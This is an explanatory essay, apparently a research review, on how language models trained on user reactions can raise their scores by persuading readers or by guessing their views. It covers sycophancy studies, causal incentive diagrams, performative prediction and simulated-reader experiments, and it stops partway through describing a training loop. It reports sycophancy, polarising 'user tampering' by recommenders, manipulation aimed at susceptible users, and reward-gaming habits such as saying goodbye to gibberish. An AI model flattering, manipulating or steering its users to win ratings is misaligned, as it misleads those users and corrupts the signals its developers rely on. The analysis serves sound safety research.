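# Telling persuasion from reader inference in language models trained on outcomes

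## Two ways a response can score better with its reader

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers shape what it writes by scoring its responses and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Those scores traditionally came from paid annotators, but some now come from the people who use the product, through ratings, clicks, emoji reactions or survey answers. An *outcome-optimised model* is one that a developer trains in this way, or whose responses a developer selects, to raise a measured reaction from *readers*, the people who receive the responses (many papers call them "users").

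A model trained on outcomes can raise its score in two ways. It can use *persuasion*, which here means changing what readers believe, feel or do, whether by good means or bad. It can also use *reader inference*, which means working out who each reader is from what they write or from stored data, and then say what already suits that person. A company that looks only at the score cannot tell which method its model used.

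### How a reaction becomes a training signal

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after a faulty ChatGPT update that April, describes how the company uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, rates the responses using several reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on readers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

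Readers seldom click, though. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the "Love" reaction on Meta's chatbot, a heart emoji that readers left on about 0.1% of messages. Because hearts were scarce, the team took the usual approach of training a *reward model*, a second model that predicts the reaction a response will get and can therefore score responses that no reader has seen. They trained it on a million examples, a tenth of them with a heart, to estimate the probability of a heart from the new response and up to ten turns of conversation. They then trained a larger chat model on a mix of this probability and scores for helpfulness and safety. On live traffic, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the version that gave them no weight.

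Where the data are comparisons between two responses, developers commonly fit the Bradley–Terry model. If $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ and $y'$ are two candidate responses and $r$ is the reward model's score, then

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

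A developer can use the scores without retraining the model, by drawing $N$ responses and sending the one with the highest score (best-of-$N$ selection), or can train the model on the scores. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of that training, which multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ is how hard the developer optimises. They show that under weak optimisation, the average level of any trait of a response, such as agreement with the reader, shifts by about $\beta$ times the covariance between the trait and the reward among the original model's responses. Traits that tend to accompany high reward therefore become more common.

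The rule has no term for why a trait covaries with the reward. Readers might give a thumbs-up to agreement because they already hold the view, and to a forceful argument because it persuades them. If both traits covary equally with the reward, training strengthens them equally.

Some systems skip the separate reward model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit, and illustrates its training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. If the programmer accepts a suggestion with probability $p$, its average reward is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so the model does best by making suggestions only when $p$ exceeds 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely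 changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), if the number of requests stayed the same. Most of the improvement in the rate would then come from better judgement about when the programmer would accept a suggestion, which doesn't require changing anyone's mind about what good code looks like.

The loop can also run fast. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor uses readers' responses to train a new version of its coding agent's model as often as every five hours.

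A reward model is an estimate, and heavy optimisation can exploit its errors. Nie, Guan and colleagues trained social chat characters at Meta to hold people's attention (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026). On conversations from real traffic, the reward model scored the twelfth version's responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure. When that version went live, depth of engagement fell by 2.9%.

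### Does the response depend on the reader, and does it change the reader?

These are separate questions, and discussions of "personalised persuasion" tend to run them together.

*Tailoring*, also called personalization, means making a response depend on the reader's known or inferred traits. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, give the example of a reader who asks what "color" a football is. The spelling suggests an American, so the fitting answer is brown. A reader who writes "colour" probably wants to hear about a black and white ball. The paper defines this dependence causally. It exists if changing the reader's background, while keeping the meaning of the question fixed, changes the probabilities of the model's responses. Tailoring does not always require inference. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied models that used attributes their readers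 had stated and were instructed not to speculate about any others, so its findings concern stated traits only.

When we say that a response changes the reader, we need to specify what changes, because nearly every useful answer changes what somebody knows. Below, we usually mean a change in the reader's opinion, or in an action that follows from it.

Crossing the two questions gives four combinations.

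| | The reader's opinion stays as it was | The reader's opinion changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Same response for everyone** | A clearer answer for everyone: the steps for descaling a kettle, in the right order | One strong argument for all: the same evidence for bicycle helmets, whoever asks |
| **Response depends on the reader** | Agreement with a guessed opinion: praise for a film that the reader seems to have loved | An argument fitted to one person: the case for helmets, put to a father through his daughter's ride to school |

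The fitted argument counts as *targeted persuasion* only if it persuades the father more than the general argument would have, because a response can mention his daughter without being more persuasive.

The kettle cell also includes less desirable behaviour. In the experiment with heart reactions, readers tended to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Under the heaviest optimisation, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and Han and colleagues found the model saying goodbye to people who had only typed gibberish. Such a habit raises the score without using any information about the reader or changing the reader's opinions.

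There are some measurements for the right-hand column. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a prompt telling models to argue with facts and evidence was 2.29 percentage points more persuasive than a bare instruction to persuade. (A percentage point, or pp, measures the difference between two percentages or two positions on a 0 to 100 scale.) Giving models information about the participant added 0.43pp. These results favour the strong general argument over the fitted one, but these were conversations, so even a model without a profile could adapt to what the participant typed.

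Agreeing with a reader's guessed opinion can be *sycophancy*, which means telling readers what they already believe or want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy only on prompts where the reader's stance is false, as the average rate at which the model endorses that stance. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, likewise count only inappropriate agreement, where the situation called for correction or qualification. They also checked whether people reward agreement in general. In three datasets of human choices between responses, the preferred response was more agreeable than the other somewhat more often than it was less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the margin was often widest where the reader was right. A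 model that learns to agree from such data has therefore learned something partly correct, though it may also agree with readers who are wrong.

### One hundred readers

Suppose 100 people ask a model about a policy. Sixty favour it and 40 oppose it. Each person gives a thumbs-up if the response agrees with the view they hold *after* reading it, and gives nothing otherwise.

If 60 of 100 readers support a policy and 40 oppose it, a model that says "yes, good policy" to everyone and persuades nobody gets 60 thumbs-up. If the model instead guesses each reader's view from the wording of the question, with 90% accuracy in both camps, and agrees with its guess, it pleases 54 supporters and 36 opponents. It then gets 90 without changing anyone's mind. A different model argues "yes" to all 100 readers without guessing their views and converts 30 of the 40 opponents. It also gets 90, from the 60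 supporters and the 30 converts.

The tie does not hang on the particular numbers. If a share $p$ of readers favours the policy, a guesser with accuracy $a$ earns $100a$, and a persuader who converts a share $c$ of the opponents earns $100(p + (1-p)c)$. The two scores are equal whenever

$$c = \frac{a-p}{1-p},$$

which here is $0.3/0.4$, or three opponents in four. That is a great deal of converting for one response, but smaller gains tie as well: winning over four opponents earns 64, and so does guessing with 64% accuracy.

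A model can also combine the two. Suppose it guesses correctly for 80% of the readers in each camp, and argues for its guess forcefully enough that half of the readers it misjudges change their minds to agree with it. Eighty readers are satisfied from the start. The other 20 are 12 supporters who were told "no" and 8 opponents who were told "yes". Half of each group switches, which brings the score to 90 again.

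| Model | Thumbs-ups | Readers whose view changed | In favour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" to all, persuades nobody | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Guesses with 90% accuracy and agrees | 90 | 0 | 60 |
| Argues "yes" to all, converts 30 | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| Guesses with 80% accuracy, converts half of those it misjudged | 90 | 10 | 58 |

A reward model fitted to the thumbs-ups has the same problem. It can predict perfectly that a response will please this reader and still contain no information about what the reader thought beforehand.

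### Levels, changes and control groups

The score leaves out what the last two columns of the table hold, and filling them in for real people takes an experiment. The experiment estimates a *treatment effect*, which is the difference between a person's outcome after receiving the response and the outcome the same person would have had without it. Researchers can't observe both outcomes for the same person, so they compare a group that gets the response with a *control group* that gets nothing or something else. *Randomisation* assigns people to the groups by chance alone, so the groups differ only by luck in age, politics, mood and everything else, and with large groups these differences mostly cancel out. The difference between the groups' average outcomes then estimates the average treatment effect.

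In the example, 60% of a control group would be in favour. The share would also be 60% among the 90% guesser's readers, an effect of zero, and 90% among the persuader's readers, an effect of 30pp. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, so the mixed model's average effect is only −2pp although ten people changed their minds, six against and four in favour.

Hackenburg and colleagues give a good example of the method. UK adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model instructed to argue for a set position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards. For one of the stronger models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the effect was 11.76 percentage points. Without a control group, a change between the two ratings could also have other causes,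 such as people reconsidering when they answer the same question again.

The *level* of an outcome, such as a thumbs-up rate, is different from a *change* in it, and predicting what people will do is a poor substitute for knowing how a message will affect them. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) tested reminders to renew financial aid in a field experiment with more than 53,000 college students. Targeting the students who were predicted to be least likely to renew was detrimental. In this experiment, it worked best to target students with middling chances, presumably because a reminder could still change what they did.

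Companies randomly assign readers to an old or a new model in A/B tests, so the extra hearts in Meta's experiment are a treatment effect. But this is an effect of the model on the score, and it would be the same for the guesser and the persuader. Each would gain 30 thumbs-ups over the model that always answers "yes".

In the 100-reader example, agreement left people's views unchanged, but there is reason to doubt that it does. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave people either affirming or non-affirming responses about a personal conflict. Those who received affirmation rated themselves more "in the right", by roughly 62%, 43% and 25% respectively. They were also less willing to make amends and rated the responses as higher in quality. Stanford's account of the study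 (2026) adds that participants judged both kinds of AI equally objective. So agreement may strengthen a view without reversing it, which a yes-or-no question would not detect. But the size of the gap also depends on the comparison, which was a response that withheld approval and, in two of the experiments, sided with a consensus against the person. Part of the gap may come from criticism that made people less sure of themselves. A third group with no response at all would have separated the two effects.

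### What depends on the answer

Knowing the mechanism helps first with prediction. Without any cue to the reader's views, the guesser can score at most 60, while the persuader still scores 90. Their lasting effects on the reader also differ. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants a month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. A correct guess about a reader has no such lasting effect, unless the agreement itself hardened the reader's view.

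The distinction between persuasion and reader inference also determines what to measure. Before the April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI had A/B tests in which people seemed to like the new model, but no deployment test for sycophancy. Even a general test may not be enough. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that training with simulated readers could produce harmful responses that went only to the 2% of readers who were susceptible.

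The remedies differ in the same way. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. That would restrain the guesser where readers are wrong, but the persuader contradicts the initial view of 40 of its readers, and a penalty for agreeing with the view in their question would not affect those responses. A simpler remedy for the guesser is to limit the information it receives about the reader. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the reader directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Removing the profile would do little about an argument that works on everyone. The content of that argument needs checking, because in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

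## What causal models say about the incentive to change the reader

Before any reader sees a response, a developer can ask whether changing readers would raise the model's score. Two theories help answer this. With the first, the developer draws a causal diagram of the training problem and checks whether changing the reader's opinions is a way to raise the score. With the second, the developer splits the model's success into a part that comes from fitting people as they are and a part that comes from changing them. Both theories are often explained with recommender systems, which choose posts or videos, and they fit chatbots less well.

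### A recommender as a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) considers a system that chooses posts for a reader and earns a reward for clicks. Its designers want it to choose posts that suit the reader's interests, rather than polarising posts that make the reader click more predictably.

The reader starts with some original opinions, and the system has a model of them, which it uses to choose posts. The posts act on the original opinions to produce influenced opinions. Whether the reader clicks then depends on the posts and on the influenced opinions. The main chain of causes is

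$$\text{original opinions} \to \text{model of opinions} \to \text{posts} \to \text{influenced opinions} \to \text{clicks},$$

and two more arrows run from the original opinions to the influenced ones and from the posts straight to the clicks.

This is a *causal influence diagram*, which marks one variable as the decision (the posts) and one as the utility, the quantity that training raises (the clicks). Arrows into the decision show what information the system has when it chooses. A *policy* is a rule for choosing based on that information, and an optimal policy has the highest expected utility.

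Everitt and colleagues say that a decision has a *response incentive* on a variable if, under every optimal policy, some change in the variable would change the decision. The incentive for reader inference is a response incentive on the original opinions. The diagram allows it because those opinions shape the model of opinions, which the system sees and which helps it choose posts that get clicks.

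The incentive to change the reader needs a different definition. Let $U$ be the utility, $X$ some variable and $X_d$ the value that $X$ would take if the system made decision $d$. Then $U_{X_d}$ is the utility when $X$ has that value but the system's actual decision still has all its other effects. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$, given what the system knows ($\mathbf{pa}$), if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ there is some $d$ with

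$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}].$$

In the recommender, this means showing the reader the optimal posts but giving them the opinions that some other posts would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions.

We can tell whether the incentive is possible without computing these expectations. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the utility. So for each variable we check whether a path leads to it from the decision and whether a path leads from it to the utility.

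| Variable | Can the posts affect it? | Does it affect clicks? | Incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | No | Yes | No |
| Model of opinions | No | Yes | No |
| Influenced opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | Yes | They are the utility | Yes |

The system would benefit from changing the reader's original opinions, but posts can't change what the reader thought before seeing them. They can change the reader's influenced opinions, which are the ones held afterward. For example, a more emotional reader's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system might benefit from showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

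### What the criterion detects

"Possible" here means only that the theorem guarantees some set of numbers consistent with the arrows produces the incentive, and the real numbers may not. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adds that the incentive depends on how much power a system has over people. If changing them is impossible or too difficult to be worthwhile, the system probably has no incentive to do it.

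The definition is also broader than its name suggests, as the example of the 100 readers shows. Sixty are for a policy and 40 are against it, and each gives a thumbs-up if a response agrees with the view they hold after reading it. Suppose a model can give a plain "yes", a plain "no" or a forceful "yes" that converts three in four opponents. If it has no information about who is asking, its best policy is to give everyone the forceful "yes", which gets 90 thumbs-ups. The same response would get only 60 if the readers held the opinions that a plain "yes" would have left them with. The two numbers differ, so the model has an instrumental control incentive on the readers' opinions, and its best policy is to persuade them.

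Suppose the model knows each reader's view perfectly. Its best policy is to agree with everyone, which earns 100 thumbs-ups and converts nobody. The incentive to change readers still exists, because if an opponent read the plain "no" while holding the opinion that a forceful "yes" would have produced, the chance of a thumbs-up would fall from 100% to 25%. The inequality only requires that the reader's opinion affects the score and that some available response could change that opinion, so it can hold even when the best policy just guesses readers' opinions without changing them.

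So the criterion is more useful for ruling persuasion out than for finding it. Changing the reader's opinions cannot raise the score if no causal path to the score runs through them. When there is such a path, the best policy may be to persuade the reader, to guess what the reader already thinks, or to do both.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, says the incentive arises because the posts influence the reader's opinions and those opinions influence the reward. Designers can do little about the first influence, so the paper proposes removing the second by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the reader's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks.

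In the new diagram, arrows run from the posts and the model of opinions to predicted clicks. The posts still affect the influenced opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the reward, so the incentive to change opinions disappears. The incentive to guess the original opinions remains, because they still determine which posts score well.

With the 100 readers, this would mean rewarding agreement with the view each reader held *before* the response. Both models earned 90 under actual thumbs-ups. The model that guesses with 90% accuracy would still earn 90, but the one that argues "yes" to everyone would drop to 60, because the 30 readers it converted would no longer count.

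People may still change under the redesign, which only removes a reason to change them. Everitt and colleagues note that the definition of an instrumental control incentive excludes side effects, so every optimal policy could shift the reader's opinions in a particular direction without any such incentive. Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation made people surer of being in the right, which suggests how this could happen with a chatbot that only guesses the reader's opinions and agrees with them. Carey and colleagues warn that if the reward depends on a proxy that moves together with the reader's opinions, a system that controls the proxy may behave just as if it were trying to control the opinions. *Path-specific objectives*, which generalise the redesign, slowed the drift of readers' preferences in a simulation, but *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) concludes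 that removing the incentive is not enough to ensure safety.

### Where the predictions come from

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Everitt co-wrote, raises a more basic objection. It argues that the redesigned diagram is ambiguous because it doesn't show how the developer obtained the click predictor.

"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. To apply this definition, the paper adds a second node for each variable, representing the *mechanism* that produces it. The mechanism behind influenced opinions, for example, is the way people update their opinions when they see certain content. One can then ask whether the system's policy depends on that mechanism.

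If the developer trained the predictor on past clicks, as is common in practice, Kenton and colleagues conclude that a system trained on the predictor's scores influences people in a goal-directed way, even though the diagram contains no path from influenced opinions to the reward. Suppose angry posts make people more likely to click on whatever comes next. The logs will contain many clicks on feeds that open with an angry post, so the predictor will learn to score those feeds highly, and the system will learn to open with angry posts. If people had instead reacted to anger by closing the app, the logs, the predictor and the system's policy would all have been different.

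Everitt and colleagues had seen part of the problem. They write that the predictor must capture whether the *original* reader would click, without the effect of earlier posts, and suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if offered individually. Kenton and colleagues accept that the redesign was probably meant this way, but object that the same diagram fits both kinds of predictor. They would trust an analysis based on the diagram only if no mechanism other than the system's own decision rule depends on another mechanism.

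An ordinary chatbot reward model resembles the redesign, but it is the kind of predictor that Kenton and colleagues warn about. Han and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on hearts that people left after reading a response. If a response earned a heart partly by persuading the reader, the reward model learns to score persuasion more highly. Training on a predicted reaction instead of a real one therefore does not remove the incentive to persuade.

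The suggested repair doesn't carry over to chatbots either. Showing each post alone removes the effect of earlier posts on later clicks, but a single chatbot response can persuade the reader before they react to it. A developer would have to find out the reader's view beforehand and score the response against that. On questions where readers can be wrong, a strict version of this redesign would replace the reward for persuasion with a reward for sycophancy, because a response that endorsed a reader's mistake would score well and one that corrected it would score badly.

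Kenton and colleagues' definition also suggests changing how readers respond to arguments and seeing whether the model's responses change. They point out that a trained model usually won't adapt, because its policy is frozen, and that the agent in their sense is the whole training process. The experimenter would therefore have to retrain the model for each kind of reader.

### Learning and steering

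The second theory starts from predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper's framework, the data can depend on which model a developer deploys, whereas standard theory assumes that the data stay the same.

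Write $R(\phi,\theta)$ for the average loss, or prediction error, of model $\theta$ on data that people produce while model $\phi$ is in use. Once a developer deploys $\theta$, people react to $\theta$ itself, so its loss is $R(\theta,\theta)$. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, split this loss in two:

$$R(\theta,\theta) = \underbrace{R(\phi,\theta)}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\big(R(\theta,\theta) - R(\phi,\theta)\big)}_{\text{steering}}.$$

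The equation is true by simple arithmetic. *Learning* makes the first term small by fitting the new model to how people behaved under the earlier one. *Steering* makes the second term negative by changing people's behavior so that the new model predicts it better.

This numerical case adapts Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin. A site forecasts whether readers will click on a topic. If the forecast had no effect, 70% of one group and 30% of another would click. But the site displays the topic more prominently when the forecast is higher, so the click rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the forecast is above 50%, and falls by 2 for every 10 points it is below. The earlier model forecast 50% for everyone. The loss is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a click, 0 for none).

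| Forecasts for the two groups | Click rates once deployed | Loss on old data | Change from steering | Loss once deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 70% and 30% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% | 0.210 | −0.016 | 0.194 |
| 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.213 | −0.025 | 0.188 |
| 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.228 | −0.044 | 0.183 |

Ordinary training on the old data leads to forecasts of 70% and 30%. This model gets a small bonus from steering, even though nothing in its training rewarded steering. If the site keeps retraining on the new clicks, the first group's forecast moves to 74%, then 74.8%, and settles at 75%, where it matches the click rate that results. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point *performatively stable*.

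The last model has the lowest loss once deployed because its exaggerated forecasts push the two groups apart and make each one more predictable. Yet its forecasts are off by more than six points for both groups, and it fits the old data worse than the 70% model does. One sign of steering to look for is a model that does worse on old data but better once deployed.

A developer could end up with the 83% model by choosing among models with A/B tests. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) distinguish this kind of optimisation, which uses what happens after deployment, from optimisation on historical data. The 70% model does better on historical data, but the 83% model would win an A/B test that scored each model on its own readers, and the developer could choose it without knowing why it won.

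The split between steering and learning depends on the choice of earlier model. When the 75% model is compared with the 50% model, steering accounts for 0.025 of its low loss. When it is compared with data from its own deployment, steering accounts for none of it, and the whole loss of 0.188 is attributed to learning. Changes that earlier versions made in readers become part of the data that later versions learn from. Kenton and colleagues found much the same difficulty in the click predictor.

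### Performative power

How much a company can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues call this its *performative power*, and define it as the average change per person under the action that changes people most. For $n$ people and a set $A$ of actions open to the company, such as models it could deploy,

$$P = \sup_{a \in A} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[d(z_i, z_i^{a})\big].$$

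Here $z_i$ is person $i$'s current data, $z_i^{a}$ is what the data would be if the company took action $a$, and $d$ measures how far apart the two are.

"Performative Power" proves that a model trained on historical data has a loss, once deployed, at most $4LP$ above the lowest achievable, where $P$ is the company's performative power and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change as the data change. A company with no performative power therefore gains nothing from steering its users. A company with a great deal of power may also gain nothing, if steering them wouldn't lower its loss.

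Measured performative power depends on what the investigator puts into $z$. Suppose the 100 readers start with a model that says "yes" to all of them and persuades nobody. If $z$ is the reader's opinion, switching to the 90% guesser would change no one, and switching to the persuader would change 30 readers, a power of 0.30. If $z$ is the thumbs-up, the guesser would gain 36 from opponents and lose 6 from supporters it misjudges. That makes 42 changes, a power of 0.42, while the persuader's power would still be 0.30. The guesser would therefore score higher than the persuader without changing any opinions. A measure of performative power based on clicks or ratings, including field estimates that use the effect of display position, cannot show whether a platform persuades its readers or only guesses well.

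The definition adds up the sizes of individual changes, so shifts in opposite directions do not cancel. The mixed model in the earlier example scores 0.10 on this measure, although its average effect was only −2pp. A randomised trial that compares only group averages would miss most of this change and give only a lower bound on it.

Hardt and colleagues also show that personalisation increases performative power. In their model, people change their own features, as a video maker might change their channel, to get a favourable decision from a company's classifier. A company that can set a separate rule for each person can move each of them as far as that person will go, whereas a single rule for everyone moves some people less than they would tolerate. People who read a chatbot's arguments are in a different position, but the result is a reason not to treat reader inference as the harmless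 alternative to persuasion, because knowing the reader can be what makes persuasion work.

### From posts to conversations

Steering is broader than persuasion because it includes changing who the users are. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes this from changing what a given user wants. An outlet that publishes inflammatory content may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away, which can improve its recommender's measured performance. In the thumbs-up example, if half the opponents left because the model kept saying "yes", its approval rate would rise from 60% to 75% (60 of 80), even though the model had not changed anyone's mind or guessed anyone's view. An experimenter has to follow the same people to rule this out.

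The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This assumption fits people poorly because they remember what they read. Hackenburg and colleagues could still measure part of a conversation's effect a month later. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption and let each round of data depend on the previous round as well as on the model. They find a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. In the worst case, the people in the training sample fulfil the model's predictions while the wider population defies them. A company that tries out a chatbot on a small group could therefore learn mostly about readers the trial had changed.

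Causal diagrams have a similar problem with time, because the criterion covers a single decision. Applying it to a long conversation means treating the later responses as already settled by some fixed policy. *MONA* (2025) applies it to agents that act over many steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning creates a control incentive on every later state, whereas a short-sighted agent, whose reward for an action ignores later steps, has one only on the state and rewards that the action directly produces. Scoring a chatbot one response at a time would remove the incentive to influence a reader over ten turns, but not the incentive to persuade within a response, because the reader's opinion just after reading it still affects the rating.

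An incentive to persuade also doesn't guarantee that a model will try to. Carroll and colleagues list limited data, insufficient training and low capacity among the reasons a system may not pursue an incentive. Models can also persuade without an incentive, since those trained on internet text seem to learn persuasive and manipulative language by imitation. And a model may try to persuade but have no effect. A causal diagram can therefore give a reason to test for persuasion, but the test is still necessary.

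Choosing the variables may be the hardest part. Carroll and colleagues note that it is often unclear which nodes and arrows describe a given training setup, and that a person's beliefs and preferences are difficult to separate. In the recommender diagram, the system forms its model of the reader before influencing the reader, but in a conversation these steps alternate. Suppose a language model asks a reader who is undecided about a policy, "What worries you most about it?" The answer shows what the reader thinks, but having to come up with a worry may also turn the reader against the policy. The model's next response then relies on an opinion that the model partly produced.

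Even when the two mechanisms are separable, optimisation gives a model no incentive to use only one. If the model that guesses with 90% accuracy can also use the forceful "yes", it gets 93 thumbs-ups, compared with 90 from guessing or persuading alone. It classes 58 of the 100 readers as supporters, 4 of them wrongly. Arguing forcefully to all 58 satisfies the 54 real supporters and converts 3 of the 4 opponents, and a plain "no" to the other 42 readers satisfies 36 of them. Of the 93 thumbs-ups, 90 come from readers whose opinions didn't change.

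## Training experiments with simulated readers

A model with an incentive to change its readers may never act on it, so researchers have trained models and observed what they do. Most of these researchers simulated the readers in software, so they know exactly what a reader wanted before and after each response. No company knows this about its real readers. But simulated readers change only in ways that someone programmed.

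### Polarise first, please later

The early experiments used recommender systems. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built one that shows each simulated reader 30 political posts in a row, choosing each one from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It gets one point per click. A simulated reader consists of three click probabilities, one per source. A "strong left" reader, for example, starts at 40% for left-wing posts and 10% for each of the others. The recommender observes only how many posts it has shown from each source and how many got a click, not the probabilities themselves.

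Readers change by a single rule. Whenever a left-wing reader sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts grows by a random factor, up to a ceiling of 75%. Right-wing readers react to left-wing posts in the same way. The rule is based on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the system with Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. With a left-wing reader, the trained system showed centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, and the clicks revealed which side the reader was on. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which the reader rarely clicked. After that it showed mostly left-wing posts. With right-wing readers the sides were reversed, and the system went through the same phases with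 reader profiles that were absent from training. It showed centrist readers, whom the rule doesn't affect, what they already liked.

A recommender can get more clicks by first showing a reader posts they oppose. Suppose a strong-left reader has a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post, and each right-wing post they see multiplies that chance by 1.1, up to a ceiling of 75%. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks. If the first seven posts were right-wing instead, they would get only 0.7 clicks but raise the chance to 75%. The remaining 23 left-wing posts would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18. This works only if the recommender can identify which posts the reader opposes, so persuasion here depends on reader inference.

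The paper calls this *user tampering*. A system exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if posts had no effect on preferences. Without that effect, training would not reward showing right-wing posts to a reader whom the system had already identified as left-wing. A researcher can test for user tampering in a simulation by deleting the polarisation rule and retraining the system, but can't do this with real readers.

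Counting clicks would not have exposed the tampering, because a crude system that recommended at random for the first ten posts, and then stuck to whichever source had done best, got a similar total.

### Taking preferences out of the reward

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* tests whether a different reward would prevent this. The paper calls a reader's preferences a *delicate* state, meaning that it is hard to specify what they should be and easy to do harm by influencing them on purpose. Ordinary training scores an action $a$ by all the reward that follows from it. A path-specific objective instead scores it by

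$$U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}},$$

which is the reward if the system takes action $a$ but the preferences $Z$ develop as they would have under some default action $\bar a$. Clicks from serving the reader well still count, while clicks gained by altering the reader's preferences don't.

In a toy example from the paper, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, but uses the short one if the person is in the river for some other reason. A recommender with this objective would not try to make readers angry, but it would still show an angry reader whatever angry readers click on.

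The main experiment uses a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers who get articles they like come back more often, and all readers grow more interested in the types of article they see. A population of neural networks makes the recommendations, and the best-scoring networks periodically replace the worst. This selection favours networks whose readers have become more predictable.

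Nobody can observe how preferences would have developed under an action the system didn't take, so the experimenters tried three stand-ins. They froze the preferences at their initial values, simulated the effect of random recommendations, or assumed that each reader's preference for their favourite type grows slightly at every step. All three versions slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. These readers come to like what they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate recommendations caused more because they keep showing a reader the same topic.

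In this simulation, reader inference changed readers' preferences even though the networks had no incentive to change them. A rival method, which moved the networks between groups of readers, slowed learning at first and so reduced drift. It eventually made the networks more accurate, and preferences then drifted further. Somebody who measured only the drift could easily mistake accurate inference for an attempt to persuade.

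### A chatbot trained on simulated thumbs

Neither simulation contains any language. Williams and colleagues moved the question to chatbots, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training that behaved well in nearly all of their tests at the outset. Their training loop imitates a company that keeps retraining its model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks:

1. The current model responds to a fresh batch of 160 starting prompts for each environment.
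2. A second language model takes the reader's part and rates each response from 1 to 10. If it gives rating $k$ the probability $p_k$, the reward is the average $\sum_k k\,p_k$.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. The model trains on both sets, and the loop starts again with the updated model until the ratings stop rising.

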